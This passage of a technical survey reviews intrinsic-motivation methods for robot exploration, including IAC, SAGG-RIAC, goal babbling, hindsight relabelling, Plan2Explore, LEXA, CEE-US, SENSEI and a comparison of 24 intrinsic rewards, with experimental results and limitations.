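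This method performed best on six of eight tasks with simulated hands and legs, and matched the best on the other two. It clearly beat an agent that received an exploration bonus but had to command every muscle directly, which supports the view that a bonus alone is not enough. For walking with 80 muscles, four synergies worked better than one, two, eight or sixteen. However, the bonus was not purely intrinsic, because the state representation depended partly on differences in task reward. The agent also still had to find useful movements among all the muscle commands in the first phase.

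Motor primitives go further and replace muscle or joint commands with a short list of ready-made movements. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) used them in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* to test 20 intrinsic rewards without any task. Ten times a second, their simulated fruit fly chose one of seven movements: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping, or grooming. Fixed controllers based on recordings of real flies moved the joints, so even an untrained policy could walk, and any differences in behaviour came from the rewards.

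The researchers placed each trained fly on a ball in the dark, as in an earlier experiment with real flies. Under nine of the 20 rewards, the fly never turned or turned in only one direction. DIAYN matched the real flies best overall, and its turning preferences covered more of the variation among them than those of the other methods. But its internal activity predicted the direction of turns several seconds ahead with 82% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the real flies' brain activity. (Another reward came closer on this measure, at 65%.) The flies had trained with sight and smell, so some that didn't turn in the dark might have done so in their usual surroundings. Still, the experiment shows that competent movement doesn't guarantee varied exploration. Kutscher and colleagues note that the primitives mostly limit the fly to walking on a flat surface, so no reward could have led it to discover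 a new way of using its legs.

The table compares the methods on the points that matter for a robot without a task.

| Method | Useful movement before any task reward? | Limits on what the policy can do | Tests with an intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly varying noise | Partly, but actuators still cancel | None | None in these studies |
| DEP | Yes | None | None in these studies |
| Lattice | Only once the policy has learned some coordination | None | None in these studies |
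| Reflex control | Probably, since the reflex needs no reward | Every command passes through the reflex | None in these studies |
| Muscle synergies | Yes, if the groups are already known | Strong if the groups are fixed | *Explore to Learn*, with a bonus partly based on task reward |
| Motor primitives | Yes | Very strong | 20 rewards on a simulated fly |
| QFLEX | No, because it needs an informative value function | None | A comparison with MaxInfoRL, but no combination |

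Intrinsic rewards combined with ordinary random exploration have already produced walking on robots with one motor per joint, such as the D'Kitty. Intrinsic rewards remain untested on a body with many redundant actuators, no ready-made movements and no task. DEP could provide the first large movements on such a body, and QFLEX could then follow a value function learned from the intrinsic reward. Curiosity rewards fade as the robot learns, which would probably make this difficult. If the value function lagged behind, its gradient would point towards things that no longer surprise the robot.

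## Choosing which goals to practise

Coordinated movement gives a robot with many actuators more experience to learn from, but the robot still has to choose what to practise. It can choose an outcome first, such as a new position for its hand, and then look for a command that produces it. An outcome usually takes far fewer numbers to specify than a command, so the robot has a much smaller space to explore.

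### Many postures for one hand position

Suppose a robot arm with 15 joints moves its hand over a tabletop divided into 100 squares. If each joint has 10 settings, the arm has 10^15 postures, but the robot needs to know only 100 of them, one for each square, to reach every square. Engineers call such an arm redundant because it can reach the same point in many ways.

A robot that tries random commands, or commands whose effects it can't yet predict, may spend most of its time learning different ways to do the same thing. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, give the example of a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward when it could have learned to push the ball in ten directions.

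Knowing several postures for one place can even make a robot less accurate. Suppose an arm has two links, each a metre long, and the target is one metre ahead and one metre to the left. The arm can reach it with the elbow bent to either side. A network trained on both postures may average their joint angles, which straightens the arm and puts the hand 59 cm beyond the target. Baranes and Oudeyer saw a mild version of this when a simulated arm learned to cast a fishing rod. After 6,000 casts its error rose slightly for a while, because it had discovered new movements that led to places it could already hit.

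### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

The best-known method for choosing goals grew out of an earlier one for choosing commands, called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC). Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a robot to practise wherever its prediction error was falling fastest. The difficulty is that a robot switches between activities. Suppose its error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it turns its head. If it simply compares recent errors with earlier ones, it appears to make progress of 0.7 whenever it stops gripping and turns its head, although it has learned nothing. IAC therefore compares errors only within the same kind of situation, and works out the kinds as it goes:

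1. The robot stores each experience, which consists of its sensor readings, the action it took and the readings that followed. At first all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences (more than 250, say), the program cuts it in two along one sensor reading or action parameter. It picks the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
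4. The program averages roughly the last 25 errors in a region and compares the result with the same average 15 entries earlier. The drop is the region's learning progress.
5. The robot considers a number of possible actions, checks which region each belongs to, and usually takes the one with the highest expected progress. Now and then it acts at random.

In a simulation where part of the space was unlearnable, IAC mastered the worthwhile part about 2.6 times as fast as random actions did. But a third of the random actions already fell in that part, so it was far easier to find than a door handle would be.

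### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. Five numbers specified an action: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of a bash, and one for how deeply the robot crouched to bite. The robot could also skip the bash or the bite. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether the robot saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next one.

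In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the robot began with a random mix of actions and hardly ever bit or bashed anything successfully. For a while after that, it only turned its head. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed without looking at the toy. It went back to moving its head, this time around one of the objects, so that the object kept leaving and re-entering its view. After that it concentrated on biting the toy that could be bitten, and finally on bashing the other one.

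A run on the real robot took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand actions, trained a model of the playground on them, and ran IAC 200 times in the model. Every run reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% reached a period of successful bashing. In 34% of runs, the robot began by only looking, then bit and bashed without a target, and then did both with a target. Biting usually came before bashing, which fits the fact that aiming a bite takes three parameters and aiming a bash takes four.

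Nobody told the robot to bite or bash those toys, or in what order to practise, but it had built-in biting and bashing movements and sensors that detected when they succeeded. It had to discover where to aim them, which is a much smaller problem than learning to move a leg.

### SAGG-RIAC and goal babbling

Baranes and Oudeyer report that a refined version of IAC works only up to about nine or ten control dimensions. The program needs enough samples in each region to compare progress, and the space of commands soon becomes too large for that. Their solution, called SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation – Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity), divides the space of outcomes into regions instead. The robot sets itself a goal y_g, tries to reach it from a starting position y_s, and ends up at y_f. Its competence on that attempt is

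C = −D(y_g, y_f) / D(y_s, y_g)

where D is distance. Competence is 0 for a hit, and the program never lets it fall below −1. A region's interest is the change in competence over the last ζ goals attempted there:

interest = | Σ_older half C − Σ_newer half C | / ζ

Suppose ζ is 10, and competence averaged −0.8 over the older five attempts and −0.4 over the newer five. The interest is |−4 + 2|/10, or 0.2. A region where the robot always succeeds scores 0, and so does one it can never reach. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a region also becomes interesting when performance there gets worse, for example after a part breaks.

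The robot usually picks 70% of its goals from regions chosen in proportion to their interest. Another 20% come from anywhere in the space, and 10% are close to its worst attempt in an interesting region. To pursue a goal, the simulated arm uses stored experience to estimate how small changes at the joints would move its hand, then moves the hand straight towards the target. When the hand doesn't move as predicted, the arm makes a few small random movements to improve the estimate. It regularly returns to a rest posture, so it doesn't have to learn to reach every target from every starting position.

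Researchers call exploration by attempting goals *goal babbling*, in contrast to *motor babbling*, which tries out commands. Rolf and colleagues developed a different version, which Gama, Shcherban and colleagues (2021) describe in *Goal-directed tactile exploration for body model learning through self-touch*. The robot picks a distant goal and attempts a series of closely spaced goals on the way there, adding a slowly drifting variation to its commands. It occasionally returns to a home posture. Because it moves continuously and keeps returning to the same posture, it tends to learn one consistent way of reaching each point and avoids jumping between elbow positions. The method has worked with as many as 100 motor dimensions, but the designer has to set the step lengths and the size of the variation.

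### Results on arms and a legged robot

Baranes and Oudeyer compared SAGG-RIAC with random commands and with random goals. The table shows how accurately each simulated robot reached test positions after practice, relative to a robot that had practised random commands.

| Robot | Numbers in a command | Numbers in a goal | Random goals | SAGG-RIAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with 7 joints | 7 | 2 | No better | Better |
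| Arm with 15 joints | 15 | 2 | Better | Best |
| Arm with 30 joints | 30 | 2 | Better | Best |
| Four-legged robot with 12 joints | 24 | 3 | Better | Best |
| Fishing rod on a 4-joint arm | 4 | 2 | Not tested | Better |

In the arm experiments, the arm could reach less than a ninth of the space of possible goals. Choosing goals at random therefore wasted a lot of practice, and with only 7 joints this cancelled its advantage over random commands. With 15 or 30 joints, choosing goals at random was still better than searching among postures.

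Each joint of the four-legged robot followed a sine wave, and each command specified the size and timing of all 12 waves. The goal was to reach a position and heading after a fixed time. Over 10,000 trials, random commands never took the robot more than 2.5 units sideways, while SAGG-RIAC took it up to 7.5. Tracking progress in the space of commands made little difference to where this robot went, and on the 15-joint arm it did worse than random commands. Most of the benefit for these robots therefore came from setting goals, and choosing them well helped further.

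The researchers also ran SAGG-RIAC on a real 8-joint arm with cheap motors, whose movements had an average error of 20%. An overhead camera covered more than three times the area the arm could reach. After 57 goals, the robot was mostly choosing goals within its reach, and it later moved on to the harder area near its base. The researchers did not compare this run with random commands. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*, Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) applied curiosity-driven learning to a more complex robot, the iCub humanoid. They observed that earlier experiments had mostly used toy problems, such as a simulated maze or a mechanism with one or two degrees of freedom.

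### Hindsight relabelling

When a robot aims its hand at one place and misses, it still learns how to reach the place where its hand ended up. SAGG-RIAC stores that movement for later use. In most of the experiments, it also counts the accidental position as a goal reached with full competence. This helps the program choose goals because it quickly identifies areas the hand can reach, and new goals then spread outwards from those areas.

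Hindsight experience replay, the relabelling method used in some of the touch and muscle experiments, applies the same idea in reinforcement learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The policy and the value function receive the goal as an extra input. Suppose the robot aims for square 12 of the tabletop and its hand stops on square 47 after 50 steps. With a sparse reward, all 50 steps earn 0 and the robot learns nothing about how to succeed. The program therefore stores the trial a second time with square 47 as the goal, so the last step earns 1 and the value function can learn that the earlier steps led towards a reward. Because the same network handles every goal, what it learns about square 47 also helps with nearby squares, and eventually with square 12.

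The method needs a learning algorithm that can reuse old experience. It also needs outcomes that vary, and Vulin and colleagues pointed out that they don't vary when the robot never moves the object.

Goals for several objects can provide that variety. Oudeyer describes how the humanoid with the joystick and the toy crane learned to move the ball that was out of its reach. It set itself goals for its hand, the joysticks, the crane and the ball, and practised those on which it was making the most progress. At first, those were the goals for its hand. Its hand sometimes hit a joystick by accident, and the robot learned from this how to move the joystick. Practising with the joystick moved the crane, which eventually pushed the ball. This took a few hours, and nobody had singled out the ball as important. But the robot received the position of each object separately, so it didn't have to discover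 the ball from camera images.

### Learning to touch one's own body

Reaching for a point in space always gives some result, since the hand ends up somewhere. Gama and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a simulated Nao humanoid learned to touch its own torso and head. Most arm postures touch nothing, so they give the robot no outcome to relabel as a goal. The torso had 250 touch sensors and the head 240. The robot used five arm joints, plus two neck joints for reaching its head.

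To make the problem manageable, the researchers flattened the skin into a two-dimensional map, used points on the map as goals, and considered only the posture at the end of each movement. The robot needed some touches to start from before it could pursue goals, so it first tried small random variations on a posture in which its hand already rested on its body, until it had made ten contacts.

Each strategy then had 1,000 attempts in total, repeated over ten runs. On the torso, both ways of choosing goals did better than both ways of choosing commands. Choosing goals by learning progress gave the most touches, but choosing them at random gave the lowest average error. On this small, mostly reachable map, tracking learning progress helped less than it had on the arms.

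The continuous method of Rolf and colleagues did worst of the goal-based methods. Its average error on the torso was about three times as large, and after 15,000 attempts it couldn't reach many of the sensors. Gama and colleagues blame the gaps between patches of skin, where the robot loses contact and can't tell which way to move. A method that works with 100 motors can therefore fail with five if there are gaps between the possible outcomes.

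In preliminary runs on the torso, the robot made about 600 touches in 1,000 attempts when it remembered the joint angles it had commanded, compared with about 400 when it remembered the angles it had actually reached. Many of the commands aimed slightly inside the body, so repeating them pressed the finger firmly against the skin. The researchers kept the experiment in simulation because so much self-contact would have damaged the real robot.

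They also examined videos of one infant reaching for a buzzer on her forehead or trunk in weekly tests between 4 and 18 months of age. Her final arm postures stayed largely similar for more than a year, whether she was lying down or sitting. The videos cover only one child, but they suggest that a single solution for each target can work for a long time.

### Where self-set goals run into trouble

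Choosing goals instead of commands reduces the space a robot must explore only if the space of outcomes stays small. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, acknowledge that measuring progress still requires dense sampling. In one experiment with an arm, the program split a region after 50 goals. If it split the space once along each dimension and needed 50 goals in each resulting region, it would need 200 goals for two dimensions, about 51,000 for ten and about 52 million for twenty. The program can leave unimportant dimensions unsplit, but it needs samples to identify them.

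Unreachable goals are a second problem. Baranes and Oudeyer enlarged the goal space for the 15-joint arm without changing the arm's reach. When the space was 100 times the reachable area, SAGG-RIAC still did better than random commands, but only after 10,000 small movements. This required an extra rule for abandoning a goal when repeated exploration brought the hand no closer. At 400 and 900 times the reachable area, random commands did better. Baranes and Oudeyer conclude that a person still has to set at least rough limits on the goal space.

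The designer also has to decide what counts as an outcome. A robot whose goals are hand positions may knock a door handle by accident, but it will never try to turn one. This choice therefore gives the robot the same kind of hint as Schwarke and colleagues' curiosity state. Most of these experiments also used outcomes that change gradually with the robot's movements, since almost any small change at a joint moves the hand a little. A latch that either opens or stays shut gives no such gradual feedback.

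### Demonstrations, released joints and learned goals

Some outcomes are reachable but very hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues had a simulated 6-joint arm cast a fishing rod with commands of 24 numbers. Both random commands and SAGG-RIAC left one part of the water unexplored, because only a tiny share of the possible commands sent the hook there. The researchers added a teacher, which interrupted every 150 movements to demonstrate a cast to a place the robot hadn't reached. The robot imitated the cast with small variations, then went back to setting its own goals. In 5,000 movements, it explored the area well and became more accurate than with SAGG-RIAC or demonstrations alone.

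That is only about 33 demonstrations, but they were unusually good. The teacher was a program that supplied all 24 numbers of each command, and the researchers had selected the most repeatable casts from earlier runs. A person demonstrating with their own arm could not give the robot such exact instructions.

Another proposal imitates the way infants' bodies and abilities mature. The robot starts with most of its joints locked, or with a small range of goals, and the program unlocks more joints or widens the range as the robot becomes competent. With 10 settings per joint, an arm with three of its 15 joints free has 1,000 postures to explore instead of 10^15. Both SAGG-RIAC studies recommend such limits but do not test them. However, the robot may have to relearn its first solutions when new joints start to move.

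Gama and colleagues' experiment gives a small indication of how locking joints affects reaching. With its neck locked, the humanoid touched its head almost as often as with its neck free, and with almost the same average error. But it became less accurate on the side of the face nearest the reaching arm and more accurate on the far side. The neck stayed locked throughout the test, so the experiment did not measure how well a robot adapts when a joint is released.

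If a robot learned the space of goals or regions from data, the designer would not have to choose it. *Exploration with Intrinsic Motivation using Object-Action-Outcome Latent Space* (Sener, Nagai and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier system that first watched its surroundings passively, learned a compact description of them, and then picked goals within that description. The paper's own method learns regions for prediction. A simulated 6-joint arm handled cups, cylinders and spheres on a table. One network compressed a depth image of the object to 8 numbers. A second network combined these with 5 numbers for the action and 5 for the object's movement, and reduced all 18 numbers to 3.

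The program then grouped the robot's experiences into five regions in this small space, and the robot practised wherever prediction error was falling fastest, as in IAC. The robot learned faster than versions whose regions were based on objects, actions or outcomes alone. It learned to predict the results of simple grasps before those of deliberate pushes. Sener and colleagues point out that the regions matched recognisable kinds of manipulation, although nobody had labelled them.

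Designers still had to supply the robot's one basic movement, a reach along an arc followed by closing the hand. The regions also came from a short period of random actions and stayed fixed afterwards. Random actions produce plenty of contact on a table with a few objects, but a humanoid acting randomly in front of a closed door would make almost none, so none of its regions would represent an open door. METRA avoids this weakness by updating its representation while the robot explores, though it gives the robot directions to travel in rather than specific goals to master.

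## Exploring with a learned world model

Sener and colleagues' robot could practise only in regions that its early random actions had reached. A world model is a forward model rich enough to train or plan behaviour on imagined trajectories. A robot that has one can explore further by searching for action sequences that it has never tried and whose results it can't yet predict, then carrying them out. It can later use the same model to work out how to do tasks that it wasn't given while exploring.

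### Surprise afterwards and uncertainty in advance

An agent rewarded for prediction error finds out how surprising an event is only after it happens. If a robot leans on a door and it unexpectedly swings open, the learning algorithm strengthens the actions that led to the surprise, so the robot goes back to the door. By then its forward model has trained on the swing, and little surprise is left. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues point out in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) that such agents seek out things that used to be novel.

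A robot with a world model can simulate leaning on a door and then walking through it. If an ensemble of models gives different predictions of what comes next, the simulated sequence gets a high score. The robot can compute this score before it moves because disagreement between predictions, unlike prediction error, doesn't depend on the real outcome.

To test how much looking ahead matters, Sekar and colleagues built a version of their agent that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience. Both versions explored without a task, then practiced briefly on each of eight simulated tasks. The full agent averaged 644 points out of a possible 1,000, and the one-step version averaged 259.

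### The Plan2Explore loop

Sekar and colleagues call their agent Plan2Explore. It receives only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and starts with a few episodes of random actions. It then repeats this loop:

1. An encoder turns each stored image into 1,024 features. The world model combines them with its memory of earlier images and actions to produce a latent state.
2. Starting from these latent states, the agent imagines trajectories. The exploration policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and so on. Because the agent never has to generate images, it can imagine thousands of sequences in parallel.
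3. At every imagined step, five small networks predict the features of the next image. The variance among their predictions is the reward.
4. The exploration policy trains on these imagined rewards. A value function estimates how much disagreement lies beyond the end of each sequence.
5. The agent runs the policy in the real environment, stores the new images, and retrains the world model and the five networks. Their predictions move closer together wherever the new data came from, so the policy has to look elsewhere.

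After exploration, someone supplies a reward function for a task. The program uses it to label the stored experience, trains a network to predict the reward from latent states, and trains a new policy entirely in imagination. A zero-shot test evaluates this policy without any practice in the environment, and a few-shot test allows a little practice first.

The table shows some of the zero-shot scores from 20 simulated tasks, with three runs each. The last column gives scores for Dreamer trained with the task reward from the start. Plan2Explore uses Dreamer to train policies in imagination.

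| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random actions | Dreamer with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| One-legged hopper, hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Robot finger, turn an object (hard) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

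Plan2Explore did best on average among the agents without a task reward, but random actions beat it on all three finger tasks. On the four-legged robot, which has more motors than any other body in the test, its walking score was not much higher than that of random actions. This is consistent with many joints being hard to coordinate, although a result from one robot isn't enough to show a trend.

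The benefit of exploring without a task was clearest when the task changed. A Dreamer agent that had collected all its data while learning to run forwards did about as badly as random exploration at running backwards and at flipping in either direction. Plan2Explore did better on all three. In the few-shot tests, it explored for 1,000 episodes and then practised each task for 150. It averaged 644 points, compared with 700 for Dreamer agents that had practised the task for all 1,150 episodes.

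World models can also guide a robot towards images worth learning from. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robot uses a world model as a curiosity signal while collecting data to improve its vision system.

### LEXA: practising what the explorer finds

Plan2Explore needs a reward function for each new task, which is hard to write for a robot that has only a camera. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) lets the user show the robot a picture of the desired result instead. Its agent, LEXA, trains two policies inside one world model. The *explorer* works like Plan2Explore's exploration policy. The *achiever* receives an image from the robot's past experience and learns to reproduce the scene by practising in the world model. Hindsight relabelling reuses recorded trajectories for new goals, whereas LEXA can simulate as many new trajectories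 towards a goal as it needs.

The achiever's reward depends on how close it gets to the goal image, which the researchers measured in two ways. One compares the latent states of the current scene and the goal, which favours scenes that look alike. The other uses a network, trained on pairs of states from imagined trajectories, to predict how many time steps separate the two. An arm can change its posture in a few steps, but moving a kettle takes longer, so the second measure gives more weight to the kettle. METRA's representation emphasises position on the floor for the same reason.

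The table gives success rates in per cent on four sets of simulated tasks. The last row gives the best result from four earlier methods on each set.

| Method | Kitchen arm | Arm with two blocks | Four-legged poses | Two-legged poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, time steps | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, visual similarity | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| Best earlier method | 0.2 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |

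Visual similarity worked better when the goal was only a pose, because the robot controls nearly everything that matters in the picture. In the kitchen, visual similarity led the achiever to match the arm's position and ignore the objects. When distance to the goal was measured in time steps instead, the arm could move a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet to match a single picture. Without a separate explorer, the arm with two blocks never discovered the more interesting tasks.

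Half of LEXA's real episodes are practice trials, in which the achiever pursues a randomly chosen stored image. Mendonca and colleagues included them so that the world model could correct its errors along the way to a goal. However, *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) reports that LEXA succeeds more often when its data exclude these trials, a finding cited in *Dr. Strategy* (2024). *Planning Goals for Exploration* replaces the random goals with goals chosen for the exploration they make possible once the agent arrives. The practice trials probably lower LEXA's success because random stored goals mostly take the robot back to familiar places, which uses up time that the explorer could have spent finding new ones.

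### CEE-US: free play with several objects

Disagreement can be a poor guide to objects if the models don't represent them separately. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, therefore built a world model out of objects. Their method, CEE-US, predicts the next state of object i as

ŝ_i = s_i + g_node(s_i, c, average over j of g_edge(s_i, s_j, c))

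where c contains the robot's state and action. The network g_edge looks at each pair of objects and produces a short list of numbers about how they might affect each other. The network g_node combines the average of these lists with the object's own state and predicts how the object will change. The same two networks handle every object, so what the robot learns by pushing one cube applies to the others, and the number of cubes can vary.

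A simulated arm played with four cubes. Its observation had 58 numbers, 10 for the gripper and 12 for the position, orientation and speed of each cube. At every step, a planner sampled 128 sequences of 30 actions and calculated how much the predictions of five copies of the model differed along each one. It then sampled again around the best 10 sequences. After three rounds in all, the arm carried out the first action of the final plan.

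The arm was repeatedly moving a cube after about 16,000 steps, or 11 minutes of simulated time. It began lifting cubes after about 40 minutes and was often throwing and flipping them after a little over an hour. Agents that trained an exploration policy on prediction error, RND or one-step disagreement rarely touched the cubes even after 600,000 steps.

An ensemble of ordinary networks with the same planner eventually interacted with the cubes too, but needed much more practice. To find out why, the researchers used a simpler world in which a ball could push objects around a floor. They placed the ball at many points and measured the disagreement between the models' predictions at each. After 25 rounds of play, the object-based models disagreed mostly around the objects. The ordinary networks had been trained on few collisions, and all wrongly predicted that the ball could pass through the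 objects. Because these predictions agreed, they gave the planner no signal to send the ball there. The ordinary networks needed more than 100 rounds to produce useful estimates.

After about 6.5 hours of simulated play, the researchers gave the planner reward functions for new tasks and left the model unchanged. With four cubes, the arm brought 97% to their targets, flipped 88%, and threw 61% onto targets outside its reach. With the ordinary networks, the figures were 83%, 25% and 32%. With the object-based model, the arm could also handle six cubes, bringing 96% of them to their targets, although it had only played with four.

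The arm stacked two cubes in 91% of trials, but three in only 27% and four in 2%. Sancaktar and colleagues acknowledge that the planner's 30-step horizon limits both what the robot discovers and which long tasks it can do. The stacking reward included a term for moving the gripper towards the next cube, which helped the planner.

With an RND reward, the same planner held cubes in the air more often than with the disagreement reward. RND rewards each new position, even if the world model can already predict what happens there. Disagreement stopped rewarding lifting once the models had learned to predict it, and the robot moved on to bringing cubes together and flipping them. Despite the extra lifting, the RND version wasn't significantly better at stacking or carrying, and it was worse at flipping and throwing.

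CEE-US received each object's position directly, so it didn't have to find objects in camera images. Each action was only four numbers, for moving the gripper and opening or closing it, so a 30-step plan had 120 numbers. A 30-step plan for a humanoid with 61 actuators would have 1,830, and random sampling would probably work much less well.

### SENSEI: asking a foundation model what is interesting

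When Plan2Explore controlled a simulated arm at a desk with buttons, blocks and a drawer, it mostly stretched the arm. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *SENSEI* that a robot can't know an activity is interesting until it has tried it. They propose using a model trained on human data to judge what is interesting.

The researchers first let Plan2Explore run for a million steps. They then showed pairs of images from this run to GPT-4, which can interpret images as well as text, and asked which was more interesting. A network learned to give higher scores to the images GPT-4 preferred, and the world model learned to predict these scores for imagined states. At the desk, the reward was

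- the predicted interest alone, when it was below the top quarter of recent values
- the ensemble disagreement plus a tenth of the predicted interest, when it was in the top quarter.

The robot first heads for an object such as the drawer, then tries actions whose results it can't predict. When the researchers removed the disagreement term, the robot had no incentive to look further, so it kept returning to the buttons, the drawer and one block, which were near its starting position.

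In three runs of a million steps each, SENSEI interacted with most objects more often than Plan2Explore or RND did. The instructions to GPT-4 listed what counts as interesting, such as holding an object or opening the drawer. But the robot interacted with objects about as often when GPT-4 instead wrote its own description of the scene from one picture.

GPT-4's labels were unreliable when the arm hid an object. The researchers therefore asked it to compare the scenes in each of 200,000 pairs from two camera angles, which would cost about $1,200 at the prices they quote, and discarded the 30% of pairs on which the answers differed. They had also used hand-written rules about the simulator's state to ensure that the pairs contrasted interesting scenes with dull ones. The robot interacted with objects more when those rules replaced GPT-4 altogether, so better image models should help. Sancaktar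 and colleagues also found that SENSEI partly reinforces the behavior from the first run, since GPT-4 can only rank scenes the robot has already produced.

SENSEI's reward doesn't refer to a particular task, but it includes outside information about what people tend to do with desks. The researchers' only evidence that its world model speeds up later learning comes from a dungeon game, and they have not tested this on the arm.

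### A comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards

These methods all rely on ensemble disagreement. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested whether other rewards would produce a more useful model. They compared 24 rewards in the same agent, built on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. Nine were curiosity rewards, four were entropy rewards for visiting sparsely explored states, and eleven were competency rewards, such as empowerment and skill discovery. Each reward could influence the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect.

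The researchers also varied how the world model learned to represent its observations. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation from the latent state. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's features for the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the features of the current one, so neither has to reproduce every pixel.

The robot tests took three forms:

- All 24 rewards ran with DreamerV3 on 25 simulated control tasks, using body sensors. The agents explored for a million steps and then took a zero-shot test.
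- A two-legged walker explored in an environment set up for standing, then took zero-shot tests on standing, walking and running. The researchers ran this with body sensors and with images only, using all three kinds of world model.
- A simulated Franka arm explored a kitchen in an environment set up for moving a kettle, then took zero-shot tests that included a light switch and a sliding cabinet.

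For the few-shot test, the researchers kept the walker's world model and stored experience but discarded its task policy, value function and reward predictor. They trained new ones for 5,000 updates in imination with the world model frozen. The walker then practised running for 200,000 steps while the world model continued to learn. Starting with a new policy separates the benefit of a good model from the benefit of already having learned useful movements.

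### Why curiosity did best overall

On the 25 tasks, the best rewards produced a world model as useful, or nearly as useful, as one trained with the task reward. Disagreement, Conditional Information Gain and Never Give Up had similar top scores. Never Give Up multiplies RND's novelty score by a measure of how new a state is within the current episode. Curiosity rewards were also the strongest family when the walker transferred to walking and running. In a game of gathering and crafting, Never Give Up raised the score reached after 500,000 steps of practice from 5.9 to 15.8.

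Curiosity probably performed better because it leads the agent to collect data that its world model lacks. An entropy reward encourages visiting rare states even when the model can already predict them, and a competency reward encourages repeating behaviour that is easy to recognise. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately from others.

The overall ranking depends on how Keller and colleagues calculated it. They ranked the rewards in six settings, four with the walker and two with the game, and averaged the best four from each family. On a scale from 0 to 100, curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. Using only the best four favors curiosity, which had nine rewards, over entropy, which had four. Competency had eleven and still came last. Keller and colleagues also count RND and Never Give Up as curiosity, though both reward unfamiliar states rather than uncertainty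 about what an action will do.

Competency rewards did particularly badly with images. Keller and colleagues suspect that estimates of mutual information become unreliable with so many inputs. The elbow problem may contribute too, since skills that barely differ give the world model little to learn from. The test kept only the data and discarded the skills, so it is weak evidence of how useful the skills would be to a higher-level policy. The 24 did not include METRA, but did include the contrastive method derived from it.

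Simple rewards often matched elaborate ones. The table shows the average gain in few-shot performance from exploring first instead of learning from scratch, as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task. The averages cover nine settings, three of them in the game.

| Simpler reward | Gain | Related, more elaborate rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the world model's own state | 17.7 | Error in inverse-dynamics features (ICM) | 12.8 |
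| | | Distance between learned features of present and future (C-TeC) | 0.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8 | Divergence between whole predicted distributions (MAX) | 18.0 |
| | | Conditional Information Gain | 10.7 |
| RND | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (a variant of APT) | −1.7 | Distance in features learned by grouping states (Proto-RL) | 25.8 |

A world model's latent state already summarises the observation, so the ICM's own features have less to add. Nearest-neighbour rewards depend entirely on distances between features, which may be why better features helped them so much. But the APT variant, unlike the original, trained its features to make states look novel, so the variant's poor result is weak evidence against APT.

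The result for Conditional Information Gain conflicts with Joseph and colleagues' finding that it works better than plain disagreement. They scored how well agents explored and solved tasks, whereas these figures measure how much the collected experience helps later. The implementations also differ, and Keller and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the gaps to complexity alone because the settings differed.

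Reconstruction worked best for curiosity and entropy rewards when the inputs were images. R2-Dreamer gave strong results with body sensors, and combining it with RND produced the best few-shot running score.

The kitchen results are much less complete. On three further tasks, RND always opened the microwave, no reward led to opening the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL turned on the bottom burner (20% of the time). The researchers ran different rewards on different versions of the code, so they don't treat these results as a precise ranking.

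The comparison ran only in simulation, without touch sensors, dexterous hands or a full-size humanoid with hands. The walker used either images or body sensors, but not both. So the ranking might change on a robot that has to combine camera images with a thousand touch readings, or one that has to coordinate dozens of motors before it can move usefully.

### When more imagination makes adaptation worse

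Keller and colleagues also varied how long the task policy trained in imagination before it practised in the real environment. For the walker with images, increasing the updates from 5,000 to 50,000 and then 500,000 improved zero-shot performance and later adaptation. In the crafting game, 50,000 updates improved zero-shot performance but harmed adaptation, and 500,000 harmed adaptation severely with no further zero-shot gain.

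Their explanation is that the game's world model predicts familiar situations well but not the steps needed for further progress, so extra training fits the policy more tightly to what the model already covers and makes it less likely to explore anything else. They didn't measure the model's errors directly. The longest condition also differed from the shorter ones in that it reused the task policy from the exploration phase instead of training a new one.

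A policy can also exploit errors in a world model. Suppose 100 plans for opening a door are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model will overestimate the plan it ranks highest by 2.5. With 10,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to 3.9. Searching more plans therefore tends to select one with a larger error, and the robot may push on the hinge side because the model wrongly predicts that this will open the door.

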